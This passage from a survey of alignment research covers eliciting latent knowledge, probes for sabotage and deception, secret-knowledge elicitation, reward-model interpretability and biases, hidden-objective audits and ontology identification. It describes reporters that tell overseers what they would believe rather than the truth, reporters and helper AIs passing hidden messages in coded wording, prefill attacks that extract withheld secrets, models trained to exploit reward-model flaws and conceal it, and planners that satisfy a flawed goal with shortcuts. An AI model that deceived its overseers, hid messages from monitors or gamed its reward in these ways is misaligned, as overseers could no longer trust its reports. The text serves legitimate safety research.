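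Another penalty discourages the reporter from reading the end of the predictor's computation, where the finished footage appears. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a theft happens, while the human simulator seems to need the footage. But suppose a thief first makes the camera show a safe diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the camera has been tampered with, the person will believe the diamond is safe whether or not it is stolen. A reporter that answers as early as possible could therefore say "safe" before the predictor has computed whether the theft happens.

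Overseers could also compare answers across similar cases. If two break-ins differ only in whether the camera catches the edge of a fake screen, a reporter that mentions tampering in only one looks suspicious. The counterexample is a reporter that computes which answers would pass every check people can make. Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this counterexample "very far from watertight", since making up consistent stories might take more computation than answering honestly.

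### What the 2022 prize added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to propose methods. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000 each. A winning proposal had to survive the counterexamples listed up to then, but it didn't have to solve the problem. The Center describes new counterexamples to the main families of winning proposals.

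The human simulator gives the same answer in any two situations with the same footage, so one group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. A reporter can earn this reward by using that state as a random seed. If the footage would leave a person 30 per cent sure that the diamond is fake, the reporter can turn the predictor's latent state into an arbitrary number between 0 and 1 and answer "fake" when the number is below 0.3. Its answers vary with the latent state and would look reasonable to a person, but they are unrelated to whether the diamond is fake. The best proposals of this kind received only honourable mentions.

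A more popular idea was to reward the translator for answers that another AI can use, for example to reconstruct the predictor's activations. Random answers are hard to use for this, even if they depend on the activations. But the translator and the other AI could communicate in code. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "the pedestal has the diamond on it" mean the same thing to a person, so the choice between them can carry one bit of hidden information, and twenty such choices can distinguish about a million messages.

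Allowing only "yes" and "no" would block this code, but the reporter could still hide information in answers that people can't check, such as those about events on the dark side of the moon. Overseers could avoid irrelevant questions, but the details of a suspected break-in are both relevant and uncheckable. Even the answer to "did anyone tamper with the camera?" could become part of the code. The Center isn't sure that a reporter could always do this efficiently, so it gave prizes to proposals that only this stronger counterexample defeated.

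Rewarding answers that are useful to people can favour the human simulator directly. Suppose the reward depends on how well a person can predict the next hour of footage, and a thief has stolen the diamond and made the camera show it in place all night. A person who is falsely told that the diamond is there will predict the footage correctly, while someone who is told that it is gone, but not that the footage is fake, will expect to see an empty pedestal.

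A prize-winning proposal by Sam Marks penalised sudden changes in a reporter's answers. In a series of thefts, for example, a thief might raise a fake screen in front of the camera faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The direct translator treats the ninth and tenth attempts almost identically, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". To use this difference, the training method needs a measure of which situations are similar, and it can get one only from the predictor's latent states. If the predictor stores its beliefs as something like sentences, adding "not" barely changes the latent state but reverses its meaning, so the direct translator's answers would also change suddenly.

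### Whether the worst case will arise

All these counterexamples work only if simulating a person is easier than translating the predictor. Christiano and colleagues describe two reasons why researchers optimistic about alignment think this won't matter in practice.

A reporter trained on easy questions may naturally learn direct translation. The predictor already represents what is going on, so the reporter may learn to put that into words and continue to do so on hard questions. Zhang's linear probes succeeded on two simple Atari games, which is consistent with this, but Zhang already knew what to look for.

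The other reason is that developers may not need to solve the problem for the most powerful systems. They could train weaker AIs by splitting tasks into parts that people can check, then use those AIs to find a better alignment method. This works only if the weaker systems are capable enough to do this research and developers wait for the results.

Many machine-learning researchers expect a system trained to be honest early to stay honest, because small updates are enough to preserve honesty. Several prize-winning proposals apply this idea by training a series of increasingly powerful predictors, each with a reporter that must stay close to the previous one. Translating the first predictor should be easy, and adapting the translator slightly at each stage should be easier than building a human simulator.

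In the Center's counterexample, a predictor learns a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, a predictor might first track individual cells and later track gliders, patterns that move across the grid. The reporter needs new rules to translate gliders, and simulating a person may be easier than learning those rules. The reporter could then answer honestly about whatever the predictor represents as cells, but give the simulated person's answers about everything else. This would be hard to catch with spot checks, because an overseer wouldn't know which representation the predictor had used for a given fact.

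The report is fairly optimistic. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. He and his colleagues had at first thought the core difficulty was finding any training objective that favours the direct translator. By the time they published, several of their penalties seemed to handle the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle.

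### Testing whether honest answers generalise

Researchers can test the optimists' prediction by training a reporter on questions people can label and checking it on facts only the model can access. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does roughly this with probes on language models. The training examples are falsehoods that anyone can identify from the surrounding text, so the same examples work for every model. A probe reads the model's hidden states and outputs a number between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning false. To detect sabotage, the researchers then combine a probe with a follow-up question for each step of a model's work.

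The paper concludes that the probes detect sabotage effectively and catch deception the model doesn't put into words. This is good evidence that a probe can generalise from facts people can check to facts that only the model knows. But the experimenters had to know which steps contained sabotage to score the probe, so the test covers only hidden facts that people can understand. A model that deliberately sabotages its work may also represent its denial as false in much the way it represents other falsehoods. A human simulator might not represent its false answers this way, because it computes what a person would believe without comparing that with the truth.

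Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, created models whose secrets they knew. They trained three kinds.

| Model | Secret | Examples used to teach it | What the auditor had to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | A word that it gives hints about but never says | 300 conversations | The word, in one guess |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | The user's gender, which affects its advice | 500 questions and answers | The gender, in one guess |
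| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | An encoded instruction that it follows but won't reveal | 43,000 prompts | The instruction, in up to five guesses |

Training also taught each model not to reveal its secret. The researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that required that knowledge. For example, the gender model had to choose between two answers, and the right one depended on the user's gender. The models did about as well as ordinary models that had the secret in their prompt. This addresses a difficulty in Christiano and colleagues' problem by showing that the model has and uses the knowledge it denies.

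A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret using various techniques. The most successful ones used only the audited model's text. In a prefill attack, the researchers write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Techniques that read the model's activations also helped consistently, but less. One of these, the logit lens, converts an activation midway through the network into the words it would predict. Another, the sparse autoencoder, splits activations into features that people can often interpret.

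Cywiński and colleagues first tried the secret-word model in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), where both kinds of technique recovered the word. But the word is fairly easy to guess from the model's hints, so a technique can sometimes succeed without access to hidden knowledge. Reading the word from activations can also be difficult. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracle usually failed to name it in a similar test.

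Prefill attacks work on models that can put their secrets into words but have learned to withhold them. A suitable opening can get such a model to continue with the truth. This is encouraging for detecting lies but provides little evidence about human simulators. A human simulator made to complete "The diamond is really" would still write what a person would believe.

The secrets in these experiments were also planted by researchers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) instead uses Chinese models that already censor certain topics. It tests prefill attacks, steering and fine-tuning for honesty, among other methods. These models are a more realistic test of concealment, but they still conceal facts that people can express and check elsewhere.

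### Learning from better evaluators and conflicting sensors

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use a model's latent knowledge by training the model with evaluators of different quality, so that it learns how its output should change as oversight improves. For the vault, the evaluators might be someone who sees one frame, someone who sees the whole video, and an engineer who can inspect the camera. Developers then ask for output suited to an ideal evaluator who knows everything, and hope that the model will extend the pattern to that case.

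The Alignment Research Center objected to similar ideas among the prize entries because the model might learn to imitate an evaluator slightly better than any in training, who would still miss some tampering. Labelling each example with the evaluator's quality makes this less likely, because the model then has to reproduce the mistakes typical of each quality level. But the training data contains no ideal evaluator, so it doesn't determine what the model should do when asked to satisfy one.

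Earlier results make it plausible that models contain information that they don't output and that a translator could report. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites findings from 2022 and 2023 that models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that hidden states can predict whether a statement is true even when the text is misleading. It also cites a method by Burns and colleagues that finds truth-related directions in a network without any labels. However, a direction for "true" and a direction for "what informed people believe" would give the same answers on questions where informed people believe the truth, so tests have to include cases where the two differ.

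Sensor tampering provides such cases. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) tests methods that start with a network trained to predict measurements. One method freezes this network and trains a new probe on a trusted set of examples without tampering. Because the measurements in that set are correct, the probe may learn to recognise either the real outcome or the measured one. The paper calls the second possibility "collapsing back" to predicting the measurements, which is a simple form of the human simulator's mistake.

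Another method uses disagreement between sensors. If the camera shows a diamond but the scale under the pedestal reads zero, some kind of tampering has probably happened. Researchers train a probe to distinguish such cases from ones known to be free of tampering, then use it to look for tampering where all the measurements agree. The disagreements provide examples of suspicious situations, so nobody has to label the real outcome. The method can work only if successful tampering looks similar, inside the network, to tampering that fooled only some of the sensors. That might not be true if a thief replaced the diamond with a fake of the same weight.

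### Where the Center's research stands now

The Alignment Research Center has since moved from eliciting latent knowledge to work based on the matching sampling principle, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account. The aim is to analyse a network's weights to estimate how often it will behave in a certain way, without having to observe the behaviour. If a model acts catastrophically on one input in a million, ten thousand random tests have about a 1 per cent chance of finding such an input. An estimate based on the weights might reveal the danger without a single example.

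The principle is a conjecture that, for any type of network and any desired precision, some method of this kind does at least as well as random sampling when averaged over random networks of that type. The Alignment Research Center has methods that outperform sampling for simple networks with random weights, and its *Competing with sampling* also reports progress on trained two-layer networks. The Center has launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its methods for random networks.

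Large trained networks are harder because training adds structure that an estimator must account for. The Center hopes to record this structure as it forms, since it may be impossible to recover from the finished weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's 2026 account, acknowledges that the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the programme closest to the vault problem, tests whether an output looks good for the usual reasons. Footage normally shows a diamond because a diamond is in front of the camera. A recording produces the same footage in a different way, and a system that detected the difference could reject the plan without translating anything into human concepts. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is "mostly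 on the back burner".

Christiano returned to lead the Center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he describes two bets. The first is that every regularity in a network's behaviour has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. If both are right, researchers could predict, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. They should also be able to tell whether a reporter's correct answers come from translation or from simulating people. He gives the Center about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

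David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Center, has published a critique of its plans. A commenter on one part, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, doubts that an explanation of why a model performs well would reliably reveal scheming, because scheming needn't contribute to performance in training. In reply, someone who has returned to the Center claims that it had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

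Patel (2026), introducing a November interview titled *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He describes a hope that AI systems will find a solution themselves. People would then need a way to tell whether those systems' answers were true or only convincing.

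## Inspecting a learned reward function

Even an honest forecast of what the robot will do doesn't show which outcomes score well, so someone has to inspect the reward function to find out. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) argues that this may be easier than inspecting the policy, because a goal can stay simple while the means of reaching it become complicated. It quotes an example from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who can't predict the turns a friend will take when driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city but can predict that they will arrive at the airport.

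Inspecting the reward function also helps to tell whether bad behaviour comes from the reward or from the training. If a robot trained on a learned reward puts its owner's papers in the bin, watching it doesn't reveal whether the reward favours binning papers or training produced a poor policy. The methods below assume that the reward function's inputs are things people understand, such as positions, images or text, and not latent states that would need decoding.

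### Different rewards for the same behaviour

A reward function can be hard to read even when its inputs are clear, because many different functions make the same policy best. Doubling every reward, for example, makes no difference to which policy is best. A less obvious change is potential shaping, which assigns each state a number $\Phi$, called its potential, and defines a new reward:

$$R'(s,s') = R(s,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

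On each move, the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with its charger in C. Entering C earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move earns 0. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the potentials of A, B and C be 2, 5 and 0.

| Move | Original reward | Calculation | Shaped reward |
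|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 | 2.5 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 | −4 |
| Wait in B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 | −0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 5 | −3.2 |
| Wait in A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 | −0.2 |

The robot's best move from B is still to C, which gives −4 once. Waiting in B forever gives −0.5 at every step, which adds up to −5 after discounting. Someone who saw only the shaped rewards would probably conclude that the robot should go to B and stay away from the charger, since reaching the charger has the lowest reward in the table.

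The same thing happens with any potentials, as long as the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. The agent gains each state's potential on entering and loses it on leaving, so only the starting state's potential doesn't cancel. For a robot that starts in A, shaping lowers the total by 2 whatever the robot does. The total for the direct route falls from 0.9 to −1.1, and the total for never reaching the charger falls from 0 to −2. Since every policy's total changes by the same amount, the ranking of policies stays the same in any environment.

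Other changes preserve the best policy in only one environment. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) describes moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same. Suppose the robot carries a glass to the kitchen and spills it one time in ten. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for a spill averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 9 for a spill. In this house both rewards lead to the same behaviour. In a house with a slippery route where half the attempts end in a spill, the second reward would average 4.5 on that route, and the robot would choose it. An inspector therefore needs to know where the robot will work before dismissing an odd-looking reward as harmless.

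### Early results from saliency maps

A saliency map shows how strongly each part of an input affects a network's output. Michaud and colleagues made such maps for reward functions either by calculating how much the reward would change if each pixel changed slightly, or by blurring one region of the image at a time and recording the effect. They then edited images by hand to test their guesses about what a network was doing.

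The researchers trained the reward networks directly on the true rewards from expert play, which should be much easier than learning from inconsistent human feedback. In one task, an agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal block in one of two corners and earned 1 for covering it. Calculating this reward correctly requires comparing the images before and after the final move, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows the agent on top of it. But the saliency maps showed that the network relied mainly on the second image. They guessed that it gave 0 if a goal block was visible in that image and 1 if none was.

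The edited images supported this guess. When the researchers removed the goal block from an image where the agent hadn't reached it, the network gave a reward close to 1. When they added a second goal, the network gave about 0, even though the agent had reached one of the goals. With many goals in the image, the reward was negative. A cleaning robot with a similar reward function might score a room as tidy whenever no mess was visible, even if something was covering its camera.

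They found another shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network's output depended mostly on the score display. The display changes at the moment the player earns a reward, so the network could detect rewards without learning anything about the game. In Breakout, the display changes one step later, and the network relied on the ball instead. Removing the display from the images made the network's rewards much noisier in Seaquest but didn't affect them in Breakout.

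However, saliency maps can't show whether changing the reward would change the agent's behaviour. When Michaud and colleagues used the grid network in a world with two goals, it gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 elsewhere, although the correct rewards were 1 and 0. Policies trained on these incorrect rewards did almost as well as those trained on the correct ones, probably because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. The noisy Seaquest rewards also produced a policy with a roughly comparable score.

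The grid network's rule could still cause a serious failure elsewhere. If touching some object deleted every goal block, the learned reward would lead the agent to touch that object. To predict this, an inspector needs to know both which pixels affect the reward and which states the agent could reach.

### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Jenner and Gleave use the ambiguity of reward functions to make them easier to read. Given a learned reward $r$, they search for the potential that makes the shaped reward as simple as possible:

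$$\min_\Phi\; J\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big)$$

Here $J$ measures how hard the reward is to read. One version averages the size of the rewards, which favours functions that are zero almost everywhere. Another averages the change from one reward to the next, which favours smooth curves. The method needs only the reward function's outputs, so it works with any kind of network.

In the corridor, the absolute values of the five shaped rewards add up to 10.4, while those of the original rewards add up to 1. Applying potentials of 0.9, 1 and 0 to the original reward reduces the total to 0.38. Both moves towards the charger then earn 0, and the other three earn between −0.09 and −0.19, which is easy to read as small penalties for doing anything else. But a plot of a successful trip would show only zeros, and the reader would learn nothing about the goal. The simplest equivalent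 reward therefore isn't always the most informative, and the inspector has to choose carefully which moves to plot.

Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid, where they could plot every possible move. They started with simple rewards, such as 1 for reaching a corner, and disguised them with potentials based on distance or chosen at random. The method recovered something close to the original reward each time. It also worked when the original reward favoured a particular diagonal path.

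Learned rewards were harder to interpret. The researchers trained some reward functions on simulated demonstrations and others on simulated preferences between pairs of behaviours. On the grid, simplification made the goal somewhat easier to see in the preference-based rewards, but they still looked very noisy. The rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the true one. Because shaping alone couldn't remove these differences, the researchers concluded that the learned rewards contained real errors.

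The method helped more with the hill-climbing task MountainCar. The researchers trained one reward function on preferences based on the true reward, and another on preferences that also took account of progress towards the goal, as people's preferences often do. Simplification made both functions easier to read, especially the second. The remaining noise probably reflected real errors in the networks, since the method produced clean curves from disguised versions of the true reward.

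The evidence for readability comes from looking at the plots, so it doesn't show how much better people can predict an agent's behaviour after simplification. Rewards with the same best policy can also differ in how easily an agent learns from them. An agent trained on the disguised reward might never find the policy that the simplified reward makes obvious.

### Rewards with a readable form

Instead of simplifying a finished reward function, designers can choose a form that people can read from the start. One option is a weighted sum of named components:

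$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

A reward for the cleaning robot might add 1 for each item cleared from the floor, add 5 for papers on the desk and subtract 8 for a broken glass. The owner can see that the robot would break a glass if that let it clear nine more items, and can change the weight if that is unacceptable.

A decision tree instead computes a score by checking a series of conditions. It might first check whether an item is a document and, if so, whether it is on the desk, with a fixed reward for each combination of results. A learning algorithm can fit the conditions and rewards to people's comparisons of outcomes, so that the ones they prefer score higher. A tree can also express exceptions that a weighted sum can't, such as a rule that clearing the floor counts only if no document ends up in the bin.

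A decision tree completely describes an agent's reward function only if the agent trains on the tree itself. Michaud and colleagues discuss earlier work by Russell and Santos, who fitted decision trees to existing reward functions and used them to rank the importance of features. A fitted tree is an approximation, so it could omit the mistake the inspector is looking for. Jenner and Gleave similarly object that a simpler model fitted in this way usually isn't equivalent to the original.

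Researchers have measured the cost of readable forms most directly in reward models for language models. These take a prompt and a response and produce a score, which developers then use to train the language model. They usually learn from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. The standard assumption is that the probability of preferring response $a$ to response $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

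If $a$ scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt wouldn't change it. An answer that scores 7 therefore isn't necessarily better than an answer to a different question that scores 5.

ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scores each response on 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity, instead of giving it a single score. Another network sets the weight of each attribute based on the prompt. A reader can see that a response scored well for helpfulness and badly for verbosity, but not which features of the response raised its helpfulness score. People also have to rate many responses on each attribute, which takes more work than choosing the better of two responses.

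A smaller step is to add readable components to an opaque model. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) combines a network's summary of the text with response length, signs of refusal, toxicity, and the similarity between prompt and response. The best version picks the preferred response 83 per cent of the time. Toxicity and similarity are the most useful of the added features, but much of the score still comes from the network's summary, which people can't read.

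### Sparse features inside reward models

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoid the extra ratings by looking for readable components inside the network in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. Their system, SARM, cuts a language model off at its middle layer, uses a sparse autoencoder to split the activation at the end of the response into a few active features, and calculates the reward as a weighted sum of these. With an 8-billion-parameter starting model, SARM has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.

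The researchers had GPT-4o name each feature from the passages that activated it. A feature labelled "harmful actions and advice" has a weight of −0.00088, and one labelled "calculations and programming" has a weight of +0.00080. Increasing the weight of a safety feature raised the scores of good responses to safety-related prompts and barely changed other scores.

The researchers compared SARM with other models on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models identify better responses.

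| Reward model | Form of the reward | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, from an 8B model | Single opaque score | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM, from an 8B model | 19 attribute scores | 66.5 |
| SARM, from half of an 8B model | Weighted sparse features | 73.6 |
| The same, with an untrained layer instead of the autoencoder | Weighted opaque features | 68.4 |
| SARM, from a 3B model | Weighted sparse features | 64.2 |

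ArmoRM scored 5.3 points below Skywork, but the two learned from different data, so readability may account for only part of the gap. SARM scored higher than both, which is good evidence that a reward model can be readable without being less accurate. The comparison with the untrained layer also suggests that the features themselves are useful.

SARM's arithmetic is fully visible, but its feature labels may be wrong. The feature labelled "ethical considerations" is also active on a routine offer to answer further questions. A positive weight on it could therefore mean that the model rewards ethical care, polite endings, or both. Even if every label were accurate, a list of 192 weighted features would fail the ten-second test for the owner of a cleaning robot.

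Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, searched for features related to safety in reward models they had trained on about 102,000 pairs of responses. They ranked 16,384 features by how differently each responded to preferred and rejected answers, then asked GPT-4o to rate the top-ranked ones for relevance to safety. They kept 32 features with the highest rating. In a check on 500 random features, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80 per cent of the time and never differed from it by more than 2 points out of 5.

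This agreement shows that GPT-4o can reasonably substitute for people in judging whether a feature concerns safety, but it does not show that GPT-4o's descriptions are right. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But the feature's positive score means it was more active in the preferred answers. Perhaps those answers mentioned the harm while refusing to help with it. Someone who read only the description could easily think the model rewards harmful content.

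Finding which parts of a network contribute to a reward score doesn't necessarily show what causes it. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) notes that an ordinary reward model calculates its score as a weighted sum of the values in its final activation. Each layer adds to that activation, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per layer. Nadaf calculated these contributions for Skywork and ArmoRM, then replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from the rejected response and measured how much the score changed.

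The components that contributed most to the score were not the ones that mattered most when replaced. The average rank correlation between contribution and replacement effect was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In a Skywork example about helpfulness, the last three layers contributed most, but replacing parts of the first two had the largest effects. Later layers can often compensate for each other, while a change in an early layer affects every layer after it. Nadaf used only three pairs of responses per model for this test, so the exact figures are uncertain. SARM partly avoids this problem because its features feed directly into the score, with no later layers to compensate, but the layers that activate those features remain opaque.

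Nadaf also looked for directions in Skywork's activations that corresponded to concepts, and pushed the activations along them. Pushing towards "confidence" raised the reward, but so did pushing towards "hedging", which should be nearly its opposite. The two directions probably share something else that the model rewards, so their names can't be taken literally.

### Hidden preferences in language-model reward models

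*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studies ten reward models using only the scores they produce. Each model scored every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or part of a word, and the models had between about 128,000 and 256,000 of them. The rankings differed widely between models trained for similar purposes. Some models gave very low scores to words for certain groups, including Black people and Jews, possibly as a side effect of training them to avoid harmful text.

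Some of these differences come from the language models that the reward models were built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with ones built on Google's Gemma. They used word lists from psychology for agency (such as success and freedom) and communion (such as love and friendship). Across questions about the greatest thing ever, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On average, the top ten answers of the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those of the Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

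The same difference appeared in the original language models, before any training on preferences, and in reward models that the researchers trained themselves with identical data and settings. So the preference data alone isn't enough to show what a reward model favours. One-word answers are a narrow test, though, and a model's preference for "freedom" over "love" may not carry over to its judgements of longer answers.

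Tests on longer responses have found other unwanted preferences. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five strong reward models and found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, all of which earlier research had tried to fix. The models were also biased towards the styles of particular language models and affected by the order of answers. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to repeatedly propose and refine descriptions of possible biases, and found that a leading open reward model often preferred responses with unnecessary spaces or made-up content.

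In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another. They tested each explanation by having a second language model edit both responses. For example, if the explanation was that the reward model gives higher scores to step-by-step answers, the second model added steps to the lower-scoring response and removed them from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passed if the lower score rose and the higher score fell. The researchers then used the results to train the explainer further.

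This training raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32 to 48 per cent for the best explainer, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-4o. More than half of the explanations still failed at least one test, though some failures may be due to imperfect rewriting. An overseer still shouldn't rely on a single untested explanation, however plausible it sounds.

From 50 pairs of responses, the method identified six superficial features that one reward model seemed to favour: padding, formal wording, repetition of the user's details, extra topics, decisive phrasing and precise statements of uncertainty. To correct these preferences, the researchers added the features to worse responses and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better ones. Its score on a test of resistance to such features rose from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference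 data raised the score to 76.2 per cent, so targeting the identified features accounted for less than a third of the improvement.

### Finding the goal a model has learned

Someone who understood a reward model perfectly would still not know what goal a language model trained on it had learned. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025) tested whether investigators can discover such a goal. The researchers trained a language model on documents describing invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and conceal that it was doing so.

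The model also exploited flaws that it had read about but never practised exploiting. This suggests that it had learned a more general goal of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, because a model that had only learned habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would have ignored those flaws.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and they found the goal using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to reveal unusual behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the goal.

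The three successes are encouraging, but investigators had an unusually direct clue because the training data contained documents about the flaws that the model exploited. If a goal emerged by accident, the training data might contain no such documents. The fourth team's failure suggests that outside auditors may need more than query access to a model, though a single failure is weak evidence that querying can't work.

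Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a similar model and its training data, so other researchers can test their auditing methods on a goal they already know. The Jacobian lens could pick out words that point an investigator towards a hidden goal of this kind, but showing that the model pursues it still requires behavioural tests like the ones with unpractised flaws.

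## Defining a reward over the contents of a learned model

A reward function is easier to inspect when its inputs are things people understand, such as images or positions. An agent that plans with a learned world model has to score latent states instead, so anyone giving it a goal must specify which latent states count as success. Paul Christiano's essay *Towards formalizing universality* gives an extreme example of a model that makes this hard. The model predicts what will happen in a room containing two people, Alice and Bob, by simulating every atom. The atoms determine how Alice and Bob fare, but no variable in the simulation represents either of them. Defining a utility function that rewards their happiness would therefore first require a way to identify them from the simulated atoms.

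This problem, which researchers call ontology identification, is to work out which parts of a learned model correspond to the things a goal mentions. It also arises for the reporter in Christiano and colleagues' vault example, but mistakes do more harm with a planner, because it searches for states with high scores and so tends to find those that the goal's definition scores too highly.

### From a clean room to particles of dirt

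Suppose position 12 of the latent vector in the cleaning robot's first world model is 1 when the room is clean and 0 when it isn't. The engineers set the reward to $R(z) = z_{12}$. They later retrain the model on more data, and position 12 now encodes the battery's charge. The reward function still returns a number between 0 and 1 and raises no error, but the robot stays on its charger. The engineers can repair this by training a probe for cleanliness on labelled rooms, if the new model still encodes cleanliness in a form the probe can read.

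The problem is harder if the new model tracks only the positions of 50,000 particles of dirt. The engineers then need a rule for deciding from those positions whether the room is clean. The table compares three rules, each of which defines the room as clean if a different part of it contains fewer than 1,000 particles.

| What the robot does | Where the dirt ends up | Rule 1: visible floor | Rule 2: all surfaces | Rule 3: whole room |
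|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50,000 on the visible floor | Not clean | Not clean | Not clean |
| Vacuums and empties the bag outside | 200 on the visible floor | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Sweeps dirt under the rug | 200 on the visible floor, 49,800 under the rug | Clean | Not clean | Not clean |
| Runs a fan | 200 on the visible floor, 49,800 in the air | Clean | Clean | Not clean |

If the old model encountered only untouched and vacuumed rooms, all three rules match its variable perfectly. Improving the new model's predictions doesn't help choose between them, because it already predicts all four outcomes correctly. But the choice changes what the robot does. If running the fan takes the least effort, a planner using either of the first two rules may choose that over vacuuming.

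Christiano's essay suggests searching for "bridging" hypotheses, which connect low-level facts to high-level ones. A hypothesis gains support when it explains high-level facts people already know. For example, the hypothesis that a certain cluster of atoms is Alice gains support if the sounds the cluster makes in the simulation match what she said. Similarly, an owner's complaint about dusty air would count against the rule that checks only surfaces. More broadly, Christiano hopes for what the essay calls universality, where people with enough AI help could make such inferences about anything the model represents.

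### Translating a goal into a new ontology

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, introduced the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent replaces the model in which its goal is stated. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and it can't evaluate its goal until it translates the goal into the new model's terms.

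An agent could avoid the problem by pursuing a goal about its sensor readings, since the set of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about what the agent does to the environment, and the readings are only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

His alternative is a map $\phi$ that assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The new utility of a state is then its expected utility under the old model:

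$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_o \phi(o \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(o)$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc requires each model to be able to simulate the other. A program translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back with a second map, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It repeats this in the other direction and for sensor readings, then adjusts both maps to reduce the total mismatch.

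De Blanc tested this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right end. The agent can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs matched the ends with the ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated utility was 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

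This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see the right end. If the goal had been to stand on the old second square, the same map would have given the new second square a utility of 1 and the new middle square 0.503. It's unclear whether the middle square should get half credit, because the original goal didn't cover a square missing from the old model.

The map also depends only on how states behave and what the sensors detect. If the owner's letter and a piece of junk mail looked and moved alike, the method could not distinguish them. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large ontologies.

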